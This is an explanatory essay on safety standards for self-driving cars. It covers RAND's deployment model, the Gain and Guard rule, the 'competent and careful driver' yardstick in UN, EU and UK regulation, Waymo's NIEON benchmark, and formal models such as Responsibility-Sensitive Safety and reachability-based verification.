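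*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is RAND's best-known work on the question. It compares allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains the model behind the comparison. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, when automated vehicles will arrive, how fast they will spread, how much extra travel they will cause, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then estimates yearly deaths with and without automated vehicles under those assumptions, but does not predict which assumptions will come true.

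Kalra and Groves modeled 500 possible futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the permissive policy saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all conditions. Over about 30 years, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths, and in some futures to more than half a million additional deaths.

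RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven in the United States after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, so they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

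A rough calculation shows where the gap comes from, assuming that adoption rises in a straight line. With the early launch, adoption climbs to 80% over 40 years and stays there for the 10 years to 2070, which is equivalent to automated vehicles doing all the country's driving for 24 years. With the late launch, it climbs to 80% over 30 years, which is equivalent to 12. That two-to-one ratio is close to RAND's, so almost all the extra lives saved come from having the cars on the road for longer, and very few come from the first models being slightly better than a human driver. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving save 200 lives annually, while cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of it save 28,800.

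The conclusion therefore depends on whether a stricter threshold would delay the later stages by many years. It would not if developers could improve their cars quickly with small fleets, but *The Enemy of Good* calls that implausible because the software learns from miles driven.

Events since 2017 make it look more plausible that a company can get well past a 10% improvement on human drivers without selling cars to millions of people. *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026), by the transport writer Andrew Miller, cites Waymo's own figures of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles, which is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. The figures cover injuries, not deaths. Waymo also had to put driverless cars on public roads to get them, so they don't support keeping the cars off the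 road altogether.

The two scenarios also leave out public reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. Kalra thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" barely better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says this did not influence the report.

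### How safe people say they want the cars to be

Surveys give some idea of what level of risk might cause a backlash. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones, and the researchers compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

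Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. This belief matters for any target based on the average driver, because someone who thinks they drive twice as safely as average will regard a car that is 30% safer than average as a step down.

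These survey answers are a poor basis for a legal limit. Few people have a feel for the difference between one death in 100 million miles and one in 500 million, and many who ask for near perfection in a questionnaire may still take a robotaxi home. Waymo's hundreds of thousands of weekly rides show that many people will accept the risk as passengers, but ride counts don't measure what risk pedestrians accept.

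### Ten times safer, and never worse

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation of people who have lost relatives or suffered serious injuries in crashes, published its own answer in June 2026. Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* contains what the group calls the Gain and Guard Rule, along with proposals on traffic law and liability. Before full commercial deployment, a company would have to meet two conditions:

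- **Gain.** Rates of deaths, injuries and crashes must be at least ten times lower than for human driving, on average across all the operational design domains (ODDs) in which the system may drive, with each domain weighted by how much driving takes place there.
- **Guard.** None of these rates may be higher than for human driving in any single domain.

A hypothetical fleet shows why the group wants both Gain and Guard. It drives 95 million miles by day and 5 million at night, and human drivers would injure one person per million miles at either time. The fleet injures 2 people by day and 6 at night. Human drivers would injure 100 people over the same miles, so the fleet is more than twelve times safer on average and passes Gain. But they would injure only 5 at night, so the fleet fails Guard.

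EU law already contains a similar requirement. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a provision that requires a manufacturer to show that its system does not increase risk overall or in any of the safety-relevant scenarios. The American proposal is stricter about the average risk and divides driving by operating domain rather than by scenario.

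The group defends the tenfold figure in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) by arguing that judging these cars against human drivers is like judging a new seat belt against wearing none. That is a good reason to demand better seat belts but a poor reason to withhold one that already halves deaths, and RAND would object to withholding it.

To address that objection, the framework sets out five stages, from simulation to full deployment, and regulators decide when a company may move up. Systems that are two or four times safer than human drivers could operate in supervised pilots. This only partly resolves the disagreement, because the pilot limits still leave some miles to human drivers. At the 2025 American rate, human driving causes 11 deaths per billion miles, while a system four times safer would cause about 3, so each billion miles left to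 human drivers means about eight more deaths. The limits could still save lives overall if they made companies reach the tenfold level much sooner, but no jurisdiction had adopted the rule when Miller wrote, so this had not been tested in practice.

Miller, who contributed to the framework and endorses it, argues that Gain is achievable because Waymo has already reached it. Waymo's figures only partly support this. A tenfold reduction means 90% fewer crashes. The 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes is well past that, but the 82% reduction in injury crashes is only between fivefold and sixfold. If each rate has to fall tenfold, as the group's wording suggests, Waymo would not yet pass.

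Miller objects mainly to Guard, which he considers the moral core of the rule but impossible to measure for deaths. Deaths are so rare that proving a low rate takes hundreds of millions of miles or more, and Guard splits a company's miles into small domains. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a year on freeways in fog. At the national rate, human drivers covering the same miles would have one death every 18 years. A year without a death therefore proves almost nothing, while a single death makes the fleet look 18 times worse than human drivers. A company with 50 such domains and a system ten times safer than human drivers would still have about a one in four chance each year of a death in at least one domain. A regulator who took "never worse" literally might then withdraw a very safe system, but dismissing every such death as bad luck would amount to abandoning Guard.

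He proposes to judge each domain by more frequent events: injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful driving that harms nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus. States would agree in advance on a common list of domains and the minimum amount of driving needed before a domain's record counts.

Injuries are common enough to make this fix practical. The United States has roughly 60 road injuries for every death, so human drivers would have about three injuries a year in the foggy domain. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have about a 4% chance of getting through a year with none. But the fix relies on the assumption that a system with few injuries also causes few deaths. That holds fairly well among human drivers, but an ADS can fail in ways they seldom do. If a car handled ordinary traffic almost perfectly but occasionally failed to see a stationary lorry at 65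 miles per hour, it would have very few injuries, but a large share of its crashes would be fatal.

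## The competent and careful human driver as a yardstick

The targets discussed so far mostly compare automated cars with human drivers as a group, including those who are drunk, exhausted or reading a message. Regulators have been moving towards a comparison with a better driver. The new UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on Britain's rules, quotes this clause and proposes the same standard.

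The choice of driver changes how safe an automated driving system (ADS) has to be. Suppose 90% of miles are driven carefully, with one injury per million miles, and the other 10% are driven by people who are drunk, distracted or reckless, with ten injuries per million miles. The average is then 1.9. An ADS that only matched the average would injure almost twice as many people per mile as a careful driver, so replacing careful drivers with it would make the roads more dangerous. If it matched the careful driver and took over all the driving, injuries would fall by 47%. An ADS can also do well against the average partly because it is never drunk, which is little evidence of how well it drives.

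One advantage of using the average driver as a yardstick is that statisticians can count the crashes. Nobody keeps separate crash records for competent and careful drivers, so someone has to describe how they drive before comparing an ADS with them. One way is to build a reference driver, a computer model that brakes or steers as a competent and careful driver would, and require the ADS to avoid every collision that the model avoids. The other is to list what these drivers do and check whether the ADS does the same.

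In May 2026 the UK proposed that the UN's guidance on the regulation should mention both, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the negotiations. A revised proposal followed in July. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept of a careful driver, including any national differences. If they use data on real drivers, they have to select and interpret it appropriately. They may combine approaches, and the guidance doesn't presume that any approach is better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same clause with quite different drivers in mind. GlobalAutoRegs lists many of the nearly 60 changes to the guidance that delegates dealt with at the July meeting in Brussels. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*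 (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption.

### Computing which collisions a driver could avoid

The EU has a simple rule for computing which collisions a car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in front of it. It depends on the time to collision, which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the ADS must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle is 30 cm into its lane,

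time to collision > v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v_rel is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time before it starts to brake, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. Each term is a time the car needs, in seconds. Braking at a constant β removes the closing speed in v_rel/β seconds. The average closing speed over that time is half the initial one, so the car uses up a gap that it would have closed in v_rel/(2β) seconds without braking. The delay before braking adds ρ seconds, and the build-up adds roughly τ/2, because the brakes average about half their full force during it.

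For a car whose passengers are all belted in, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the three terms are 1.39, 0.1 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to a threshold of 1.64 seconds. Hard braking would throw standing passengers to the floor, so for a shuttle that carries them the regulation lowers β to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 seconds, which raises the threshold to 3.63 seconds at the same closing speed.

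| Closing speed | Threshold, belted passengers | Gap at that moment | Threshold, standing passengers | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 4 m | 1.32 s | 7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 13 m | 2.47 s | 27 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 27 m | 3.63 s | 61 m |

A higher threshold is more lenient. If a car cuts in 40 metres ahead at a closing speed of 60 km/h, an ADS with belted passengers must avoid a collision, but the shuttle is not required to. This leniency applies only when a car or similar vehicle cuts in. For pedestrians and cyclists, the shuttle must brake at 6 m/s² even with standing passengers.

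The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Below the threshold, the ADS may aim to soften the collision instead of avoiding it, if the manufacturer can show that this is safer. The thresholds are the same in all weather. A car that can decelerate at only 2 m/s² on ice cannot meet them by braking, at any closing speed, so its manufacturer would have to exclude ice from the operational design domain (ODD), rely on steering, or justify different parameters to the approval authority.

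No human driver starts braking a tenth of a second after a car crosses the line, though that reaction time suits a computer already tracking the other car. The Commission assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds elsewhere in the same regulation, for a driver approaching an ADS that is turning across traffic with priority. With that figure in the cut-in formula, the 60 km/h threshold would be 3.04 seconds. The 1.5 seconds is deliberately generous, because the turning car should not force anyone into an emergency stop, but the contrast shows how much the reaction time assigned to a "driver" in a regulation depends on the drafters' purpose.

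### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. It sets exact numbers for some situations. In the original text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the minimum gap to the car in front rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. For situations without a number, the standard is what a "competent and careful human driver" could do to minimise the risk.

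An annex turns this driver into a model, using research from Japan. The model driver notices a possible cut-in when another car's centre has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since cars wander by less than that in ordinary driving. Assessing the risk takes 0.4 seconds, and moving to the brake takes another 0.75. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². Engineers run the model through many combinations of speed, gap and sideways movement. The automated system must avoid every collision that the model driver avoids, because those collisions count as preventable.

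At a closing speed of 60 km/h, this driver needs about 2.55 seconds, counted from the moment they notice the other car drifting. The EU's 1.64 seconds is counted from a later moment, when that car is 30 cm over the lane line. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide that has drifted 0.375 metres when the driver notices it has another 0.725 metres to go before it reaches that point. If it moves sideways at 1 metre per second, that takes about 0.7 seconds, and the driver then needs about 1.8 more, which is slightly worse than the EU rule demands. If the car drifts at half that speed, the driver needs only 1.1 more seconds and does better than the rule. A person who sees a car drifting and prepares to brake can make up for slow reactions, but a formula that starts at the lane line doesn't count this preparation.

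A later version of the regulation adds a second model, from the Commission's research centre, that relies more on anticipation. Instead of waiting for a trigger, it gives a situation two grades, each on a continuous scale from safe to unsafe. The first depends on whether the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard, and the second on whether the two are already on course to collide. The model brakes gently when the first grade worsens and harder when the second does. Its reaction time is also 0.75 seconds, but it can avoid some collisions that the first model cannot, because it starts to slow earlier.

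### A driver who never looks away

Waymo published its own reference driver in 2022 and called it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them reacts. NIEON's response time depends on how the conflict develops, unlike the fixed delay in the UN's first model. Its designers assumed that drivers react to surprise. For example, a driver expects an oncoming car to go straight on, sees it begin to turn across the road, and responds once there is enough evidence that the expectation was wrong. That evidence may build up almost at once or over a second or more. The researchers fitted the model to recorded crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were sober and looking the right way. Once it responds, NIEON brakes and steers about as hard as people do in emergencies.

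Waymo then tested NIEON and its own software in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Each took the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

Waymo's system prevented more of the simulated crashes than NIEON did, by a margin of one in eight. Waymo had reconstructed only 72 fatal crashes, and not all of them involved a second driver who could have responded, so the difference is only a handful of crashes. Waymo also built the model, chose the crashes and ran the simulations. Still, NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since no real driver always looks in the right place. The Department for Transport notes that one operator compares its system with an "ideal human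 driver" of this kind, and thinks such a driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

NIEON, which models a driver with perfect attention, still crashed in more than a third of these cases. If a regulator adopted NIEON as the standard and treated those crashes as unavoidable, an ADS could have the same crashes and still pass, even though Waymo's results suggest that a machine can avoid some of them.

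NIEON also models a driver's response only from the start of a conflict, and much of what makes a driver careful happens earlier. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans, the car was travelling at 30 miles per hour and had 0.9 seconds to spare before it had to brake. A driver who had slowed to 20 because of the vans would have had about 2.1 seconds, a gain that faster reactions could hardly match. When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the EU regulation requires only that the ADS cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, so a car approaching at 30 miles per hour could still hit the person at 17. The regulation separately requires the ADS to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but gives no number for this.

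### Britain's list of behaviours

Britain describes the careful driver by behaviour. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can use it to do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes, and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make Great Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

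The choice of driver took several years. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on reforming the law, considered three standards before their joint report of January 2022:

- **Option A:** as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Option B:** as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault.
- **Option C:** safer overall than the average human driver.

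Option C is the most lenient. Option B is the strictest if it applies to a whole fleet, because a single crash caused by the software would breach it, whereas even a careful person has an occasional lapse. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about almost everything else. The report's table of contents, on the Scottish Law Commission's website, has headings for the views that all three standards were too low and that a standard must be measurable. The commissions left the choice to ministers. The previous government then proposed option A, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed.

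The draft statement of June 2026 keeps option A and sets out ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times, including in unexpected events
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions
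6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits they are designed for
10. take account of the territory where they operate

The first five and the seventh could apply equally to a human learning to drive. They come from what the public and organisations told the department when it asked how good drivers behave. The ninth and tenth are specific to machines. Under the tenth, a manufacturer that compares its system with human drivers must use data from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules, so a company with a large American dataset could not simply reuse it.

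None of the principles includes a number. To apply the third to the parked vans, an assessor would check whether the car slows as it approaches them and gives them room, much as an examiner would with a learner. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for motorway lane-keeping systems. The Dutch authority defines a careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is a much higher standard than passing the driving test.

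### Why the government refused a number

One respondent to the department's 2025 call for evidence and one participant in its public workshops suggested a numerical standard. Such a standard could require a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of human drivers. The department gives several reasons for refusing to set one.

The main problem is a shortage of evidence. Britain has no large driverless fleet, and the Department for Transport expects pilots to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. About 30,000 people a year die or are seriously injured on British roads, over some 330 billion vehicle miles, which is roughly one person every 11 million miles. A pilot of 100 cars that each drive 30,000 miles a year would cover 3 million miles a year. To show with 95% confidence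 that its casualty rate was lower than the national one, the pilot would have to cover about 33 million miles without a death or serious injury, which would take about 11 years. Showing that its rate was lower than a careful driver's would take even longer.

The department also points out that safety varies between types of road, that local data can be limited, and that problems in some police forces have made their collision records unreliable. Collision rates are a lagging measure, so the minister could not know when authorising a vehicle whether it would meet the target.

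These are good reasons not to make a casualty rate a condition for entering the market, but weaker reasons not to set any numerical target. The minister must assess the fleet's performance every year and publish the conclusions, and by then there will be miles driven from which to calculate a rate. A target for the fifth year of service would avoid the timing problem. A numerical target can also apply to behaviour in a simulated conflict, as in the EU's cut-in rule, which requires no casualty records.

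Without a number, the government infers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will be safer overall. It cites Waymo's American crash record in support, but that record covers a single company and compares its cars with human benchmarks that include careless drivers. The record shows that one ADS can beat the average, but it doesn't measure how that ADS compares with option A.

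The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, a transport technology industry body, supports the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the government to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. The government appears not to have published a response by early December 2026, so the wording could still change.

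### Is the yardstick clear enough?

People in the department's workshops could easily describe careful driving, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. Official texts also differ on how closely a careful driver may follow the car ahead. At 60 km/h, UN Regulation 157 allows a gap as short as 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres. Britain's Highway Code recommends at least two seconds on high-speed roads, which is 33 metres at that speed.

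The phrase's long history in British criminal law is probably the best answer to the charge that it is vague. A motorist commits careless driving by falling below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and courts have applied that test for years without a formula. But a court judges one piece of driving after the event, when the facts are known, whereas an approval authority has to judge in advance how a system will behave in millions of situations, most of them untested. The standard may therefore work better for deciding whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable than whether to let 10,000 cars onto the road. The department hopes to use the principles for both, since they could also inform sanctions after a collision.

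### Is it too low for a machine?

Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence thought the standard should be higher than a competent and careful human driver. An ADS can look in every direction at once and never gets tired, so holding it to the level of a good human driver may not make full use of its abilities. The department also cites a study by DG Cities, an urban innovation company, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

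The government replies that option A already sets a standard well above average driving, that the UN uses the same standard, and that extra British requirements would delay vehicles that might save lives. One respondent added that very cautious cars might provoke people behind them to drive aggressively. The argument about delay has some force, for the reasons discussed with RAND's model, but how much depends on how far today's systems are from meeting a higher standard.

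The government also objects, less convincingly, that nobody has defined a standard higher than careful and competent, or a way to measure one. But its own call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent either, and the government went ahead by listing behaviours. For specific conflicts, a higher standard is easy to write down. A regulator could shorten the UN model driver's 0.75-second delay to 0.2 seconds, and the model would then avoid more collisions. The EU's 0.1 seconds is an existing example. Manufacturers could test whether they can meet a stricter model in every scenario. The Act allows a level "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful drivers, so ministers could raise the standard later without a new law.

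### Failures no careful driver would have

The robotaxi that drove into an articulated bus made a mistake that no attentive person would make, so it plainly fell below the yardstick. But such a fault is difficult to find before a crash.

A human driving test can be short because people resemble one another. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a blue coat can assume that the learner would also stop for one in yellow. With a neural network, that assumption may be wrong if the training data had a gap. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a machine will behave elsewhere. An undiscovered fault also affects more cars. A motorist who misjudges articulated buses is a danger on one road at a time, but if software has that fault, so does every car in a fleet of 4,000 that runs it.

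The department accepts that automated vehicles may drive in ways that "look and feel different to a human" and may bring different risks. It considers more than a driving test. Developers can submit evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the UN's approval process also covers how the manufacturer manages safety and supports its claim that the vehicle is safe. These checks are meant to find unfamiliar failures that a list of good human habits would miss, so they matter more when the yardstick is applied to a machine than to a person.

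Some people would also reply that strange failures matter less than the total harm. Suppose a fleet halves the number of injuries on its routes but hits a stationary bus once a year. It achieves the Act's aim of making the roads safer, and it may well be as safe overall as careful drivers. But each bus collision breaches the third principle, on responding to hazards, and the draft gives no rule for weighing these breaches against the reduction in injuries. The minister must have "particular regard" to the principles, but can still authorise the fleet, require a repair first, or keep it away from bus routes until the repair is done.

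## Mathematical rules for safe driving

A mathematical proof can cover every driving situation of a given kind if its assumptions hold, whereas tests can only sample them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed defining safe driving mathematically, in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

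"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" first argues that test driving could never be enough to show that a self-driving car is safe. It assumes that the public would accept no more than one death per billion hours of automated driving, a limit a hundred times stricter than the EU's indicative figure. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The argument is weaker if the public would accept a higher rate. By the same rough calculation, the EU figure would take about 300 million miles to demonstrate. Waymo had driven 271 million by June 2026, though not with a single version of its software.

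They also rejected the promise of no crashes at all. A car on a busy motorway, with vehicles in front, behind and on both sides, can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. The only way to avoid that position is to stay in the car park. They aimed instead for a car that never causes a crash, and tried to express the "reasonable care" of negligence law in equations. RSS has five rules:

1. Do not run into the vehicle ahead.
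2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way when someone is already in your path.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

### The gap between two cars

The first rule depends on a safe gap. The rear car must be able to stop in time even if the front car brakes hard at a moment when the rear car is speeding up. The smallest gap that allows this is

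d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

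For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (b_max). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond (ρ) and accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during that time, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s² (b_min), it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 40.4 metres. If b_min is 6 m/s², the rear car's braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the safe gap to 22 metres.

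Automatic emergency brakes usually rely on time to collision, as the EU's cut-in rule does. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) shows the weakness of this measure with an extreme case. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 3 centimetres behind another at 9.99 m/s, is three seconds from a collision, so an emergency brake set to activate two seconds before a collision would not activate. Under RSS, the gap is far too small because the front car might brake.

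### Why a compliant car never runs into the one ahead

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but they are not in danger until one drifts towards the other. The "proper response" required of each car depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the sideways distance, the cars must stop moving towards each other. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder after its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

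The proof uses induction to show that one safe moment always leads to another. It starts with a parked car, which has not hit anyone. Once the car is moving, suppose the gap shrinks to d for the first time. By definition, d is just large enough for the proper response to end without contact, so as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_max, the rear car will either regain a safe gap or stop behind the front car. If it regains the gap, the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to d. If it stops, it must wait until the gap is safe before moving off. The rear car therefore avoids a collision in every dangerous situation, which is the only kind in which a collision can happen.

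Because of this structure, the software can check a condition in the present instead of simulating the next ten minutes of traffic, as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, explains. The software can also assess each neighbouring vehicle separately, then apply the hardest braking that any of them requires. This works only because no rule requires a car to speed up. If a car in front had to accelerate away from a tailgater, a car in the middle of a queue might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

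Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden traffic. They conclude that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of one part of the argument, the lengthwise rule, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

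### The price of a cautious assumption

Engineers use the term "safety envelope" for the distances and speeds that satisfy such a rule. Its size depends on the parameters, and the proof holds whether they are strict or lenient. The table gives the safe gap at 20 m/s for several choices, with ρ and a as before. The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly that gap.

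| Rear car brakes at least at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most at (m/s²) | Safe gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 40 m | 2.0 | 1,590 |
| 6 | 8 | 22 m | 1.1 | 2,670 |
| 6 | 10 | 27 m | 1.4 | 2,250 |
| 6 | no limit (stops instantly) | 47 m | 2.4 | 1,380 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so a fleet that followed the first row would slow heavy traffic. Human drivers would also keep moving into the 40-metre gaps in front of the fleet's cars, which would have to drop back each time.

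The second row avoids this but leaves less room for error. Suppose a car keeps a 22-metre gap because its developers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at about 27 mph. If the road is dry but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² because it has excellent tyres, the impact speed is about 17 mph. The proof is valid in both cases, but one of its assumptions was false.

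Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values, since these values determine what one road user may assume about another. That would make the choice public, but regulators would still have to decide how much risk to accept for how much traffic. Setting a value in metres per second squared therefore still requires a judgement about what risk is "unreasonable".

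### What IEEE 2846 standardises

Engineers have agreed on which assumptions a developer has to make, but not on their values. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, requires assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

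The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of a set of common situations. When one car follows another, the developer must assume a maximum for how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the limits cover walking speed, how quickly the person can change direction, and response time. At a junction with a blocked view, they also cover how fast a hidden road user might accelerate. Developers can use these limits in RSS or in any other model of safe driving.

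The standard does not set values for the limits. Regulators had set very few when the working group presented its draft in January 2022, and the group could cite only two precedents: a German rule that a car may assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN rule that treats braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure for b_max gives the third row of the table. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, advises developers on how to find and justify values.

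The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, puts perception and prediction errors outside the scope of IEEE 2846 and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The 2022 presentation therefore overstates what the standard does when it describes it as the only one that provides "a framework for acceptable risk". Two companies could both comply while one assumes pedestrians never exceed a brisk walk and the other allows for a sprint. The benefit is that each has to write down its assumption, so a regulator can question it.

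### Checking every legal move

Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich and several colleagues have developed a different kind of proof. Their software checks each planned movement while the car is driving, instead of applying a fixed distance formula. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives with an early version at Carnegie Mellon University.

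Reachability analysis means computing everywhere another road user could reach. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 4 m/s², it will have travelled between 6 and 12 metres after one second, between 6 and 28 after two, and between 6 and 48 after three. Assuming that the car obeys a speed limit of 50 km/h reduces the three-second maximum to 40 metres.

These regions grow so fast that a car which had to stay out of all of them for ten seconds could hardly move. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid this by verifying only a short piece of the plan together with a way out. The software repeats four steps many times as the car drives:

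1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software computes every legal movement of those road users and finds the last moment at which the car could still escape if they did something less likely.
3. It keeps the plan up to that moment and adds a fallback path from there to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
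4. If it finds such a fallback, the car drives on. If not, the car follows the fallback from the previous round, which the software has already verified.

This is also an induction, since the car keeps each verified escape until it has another. The planner therefore does not need to be trustworthy. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, tested this in more than a hundred runs with a BMW 7-series, some with randomly generated plans and others among simulated cars and pedestrians. In every scenario the car executed only safe paths.

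*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) then tested the method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The vehicle again followed only safe paths, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. The method did not make the car overly cautious in these tests.

These are good results for a method meant to work with any planner, but the tests were fairly small, and BMW helped to fund them. People in recorded traffic also cannot react to the automated car. If it makes an unexpected fallback stop, the recorded driver behind will not brake late or swerve, as a real one might. A hundred test runs can show that the software computes its fallbacks in time, but they provide much less evidence about how often its assumptions fail on public roads.

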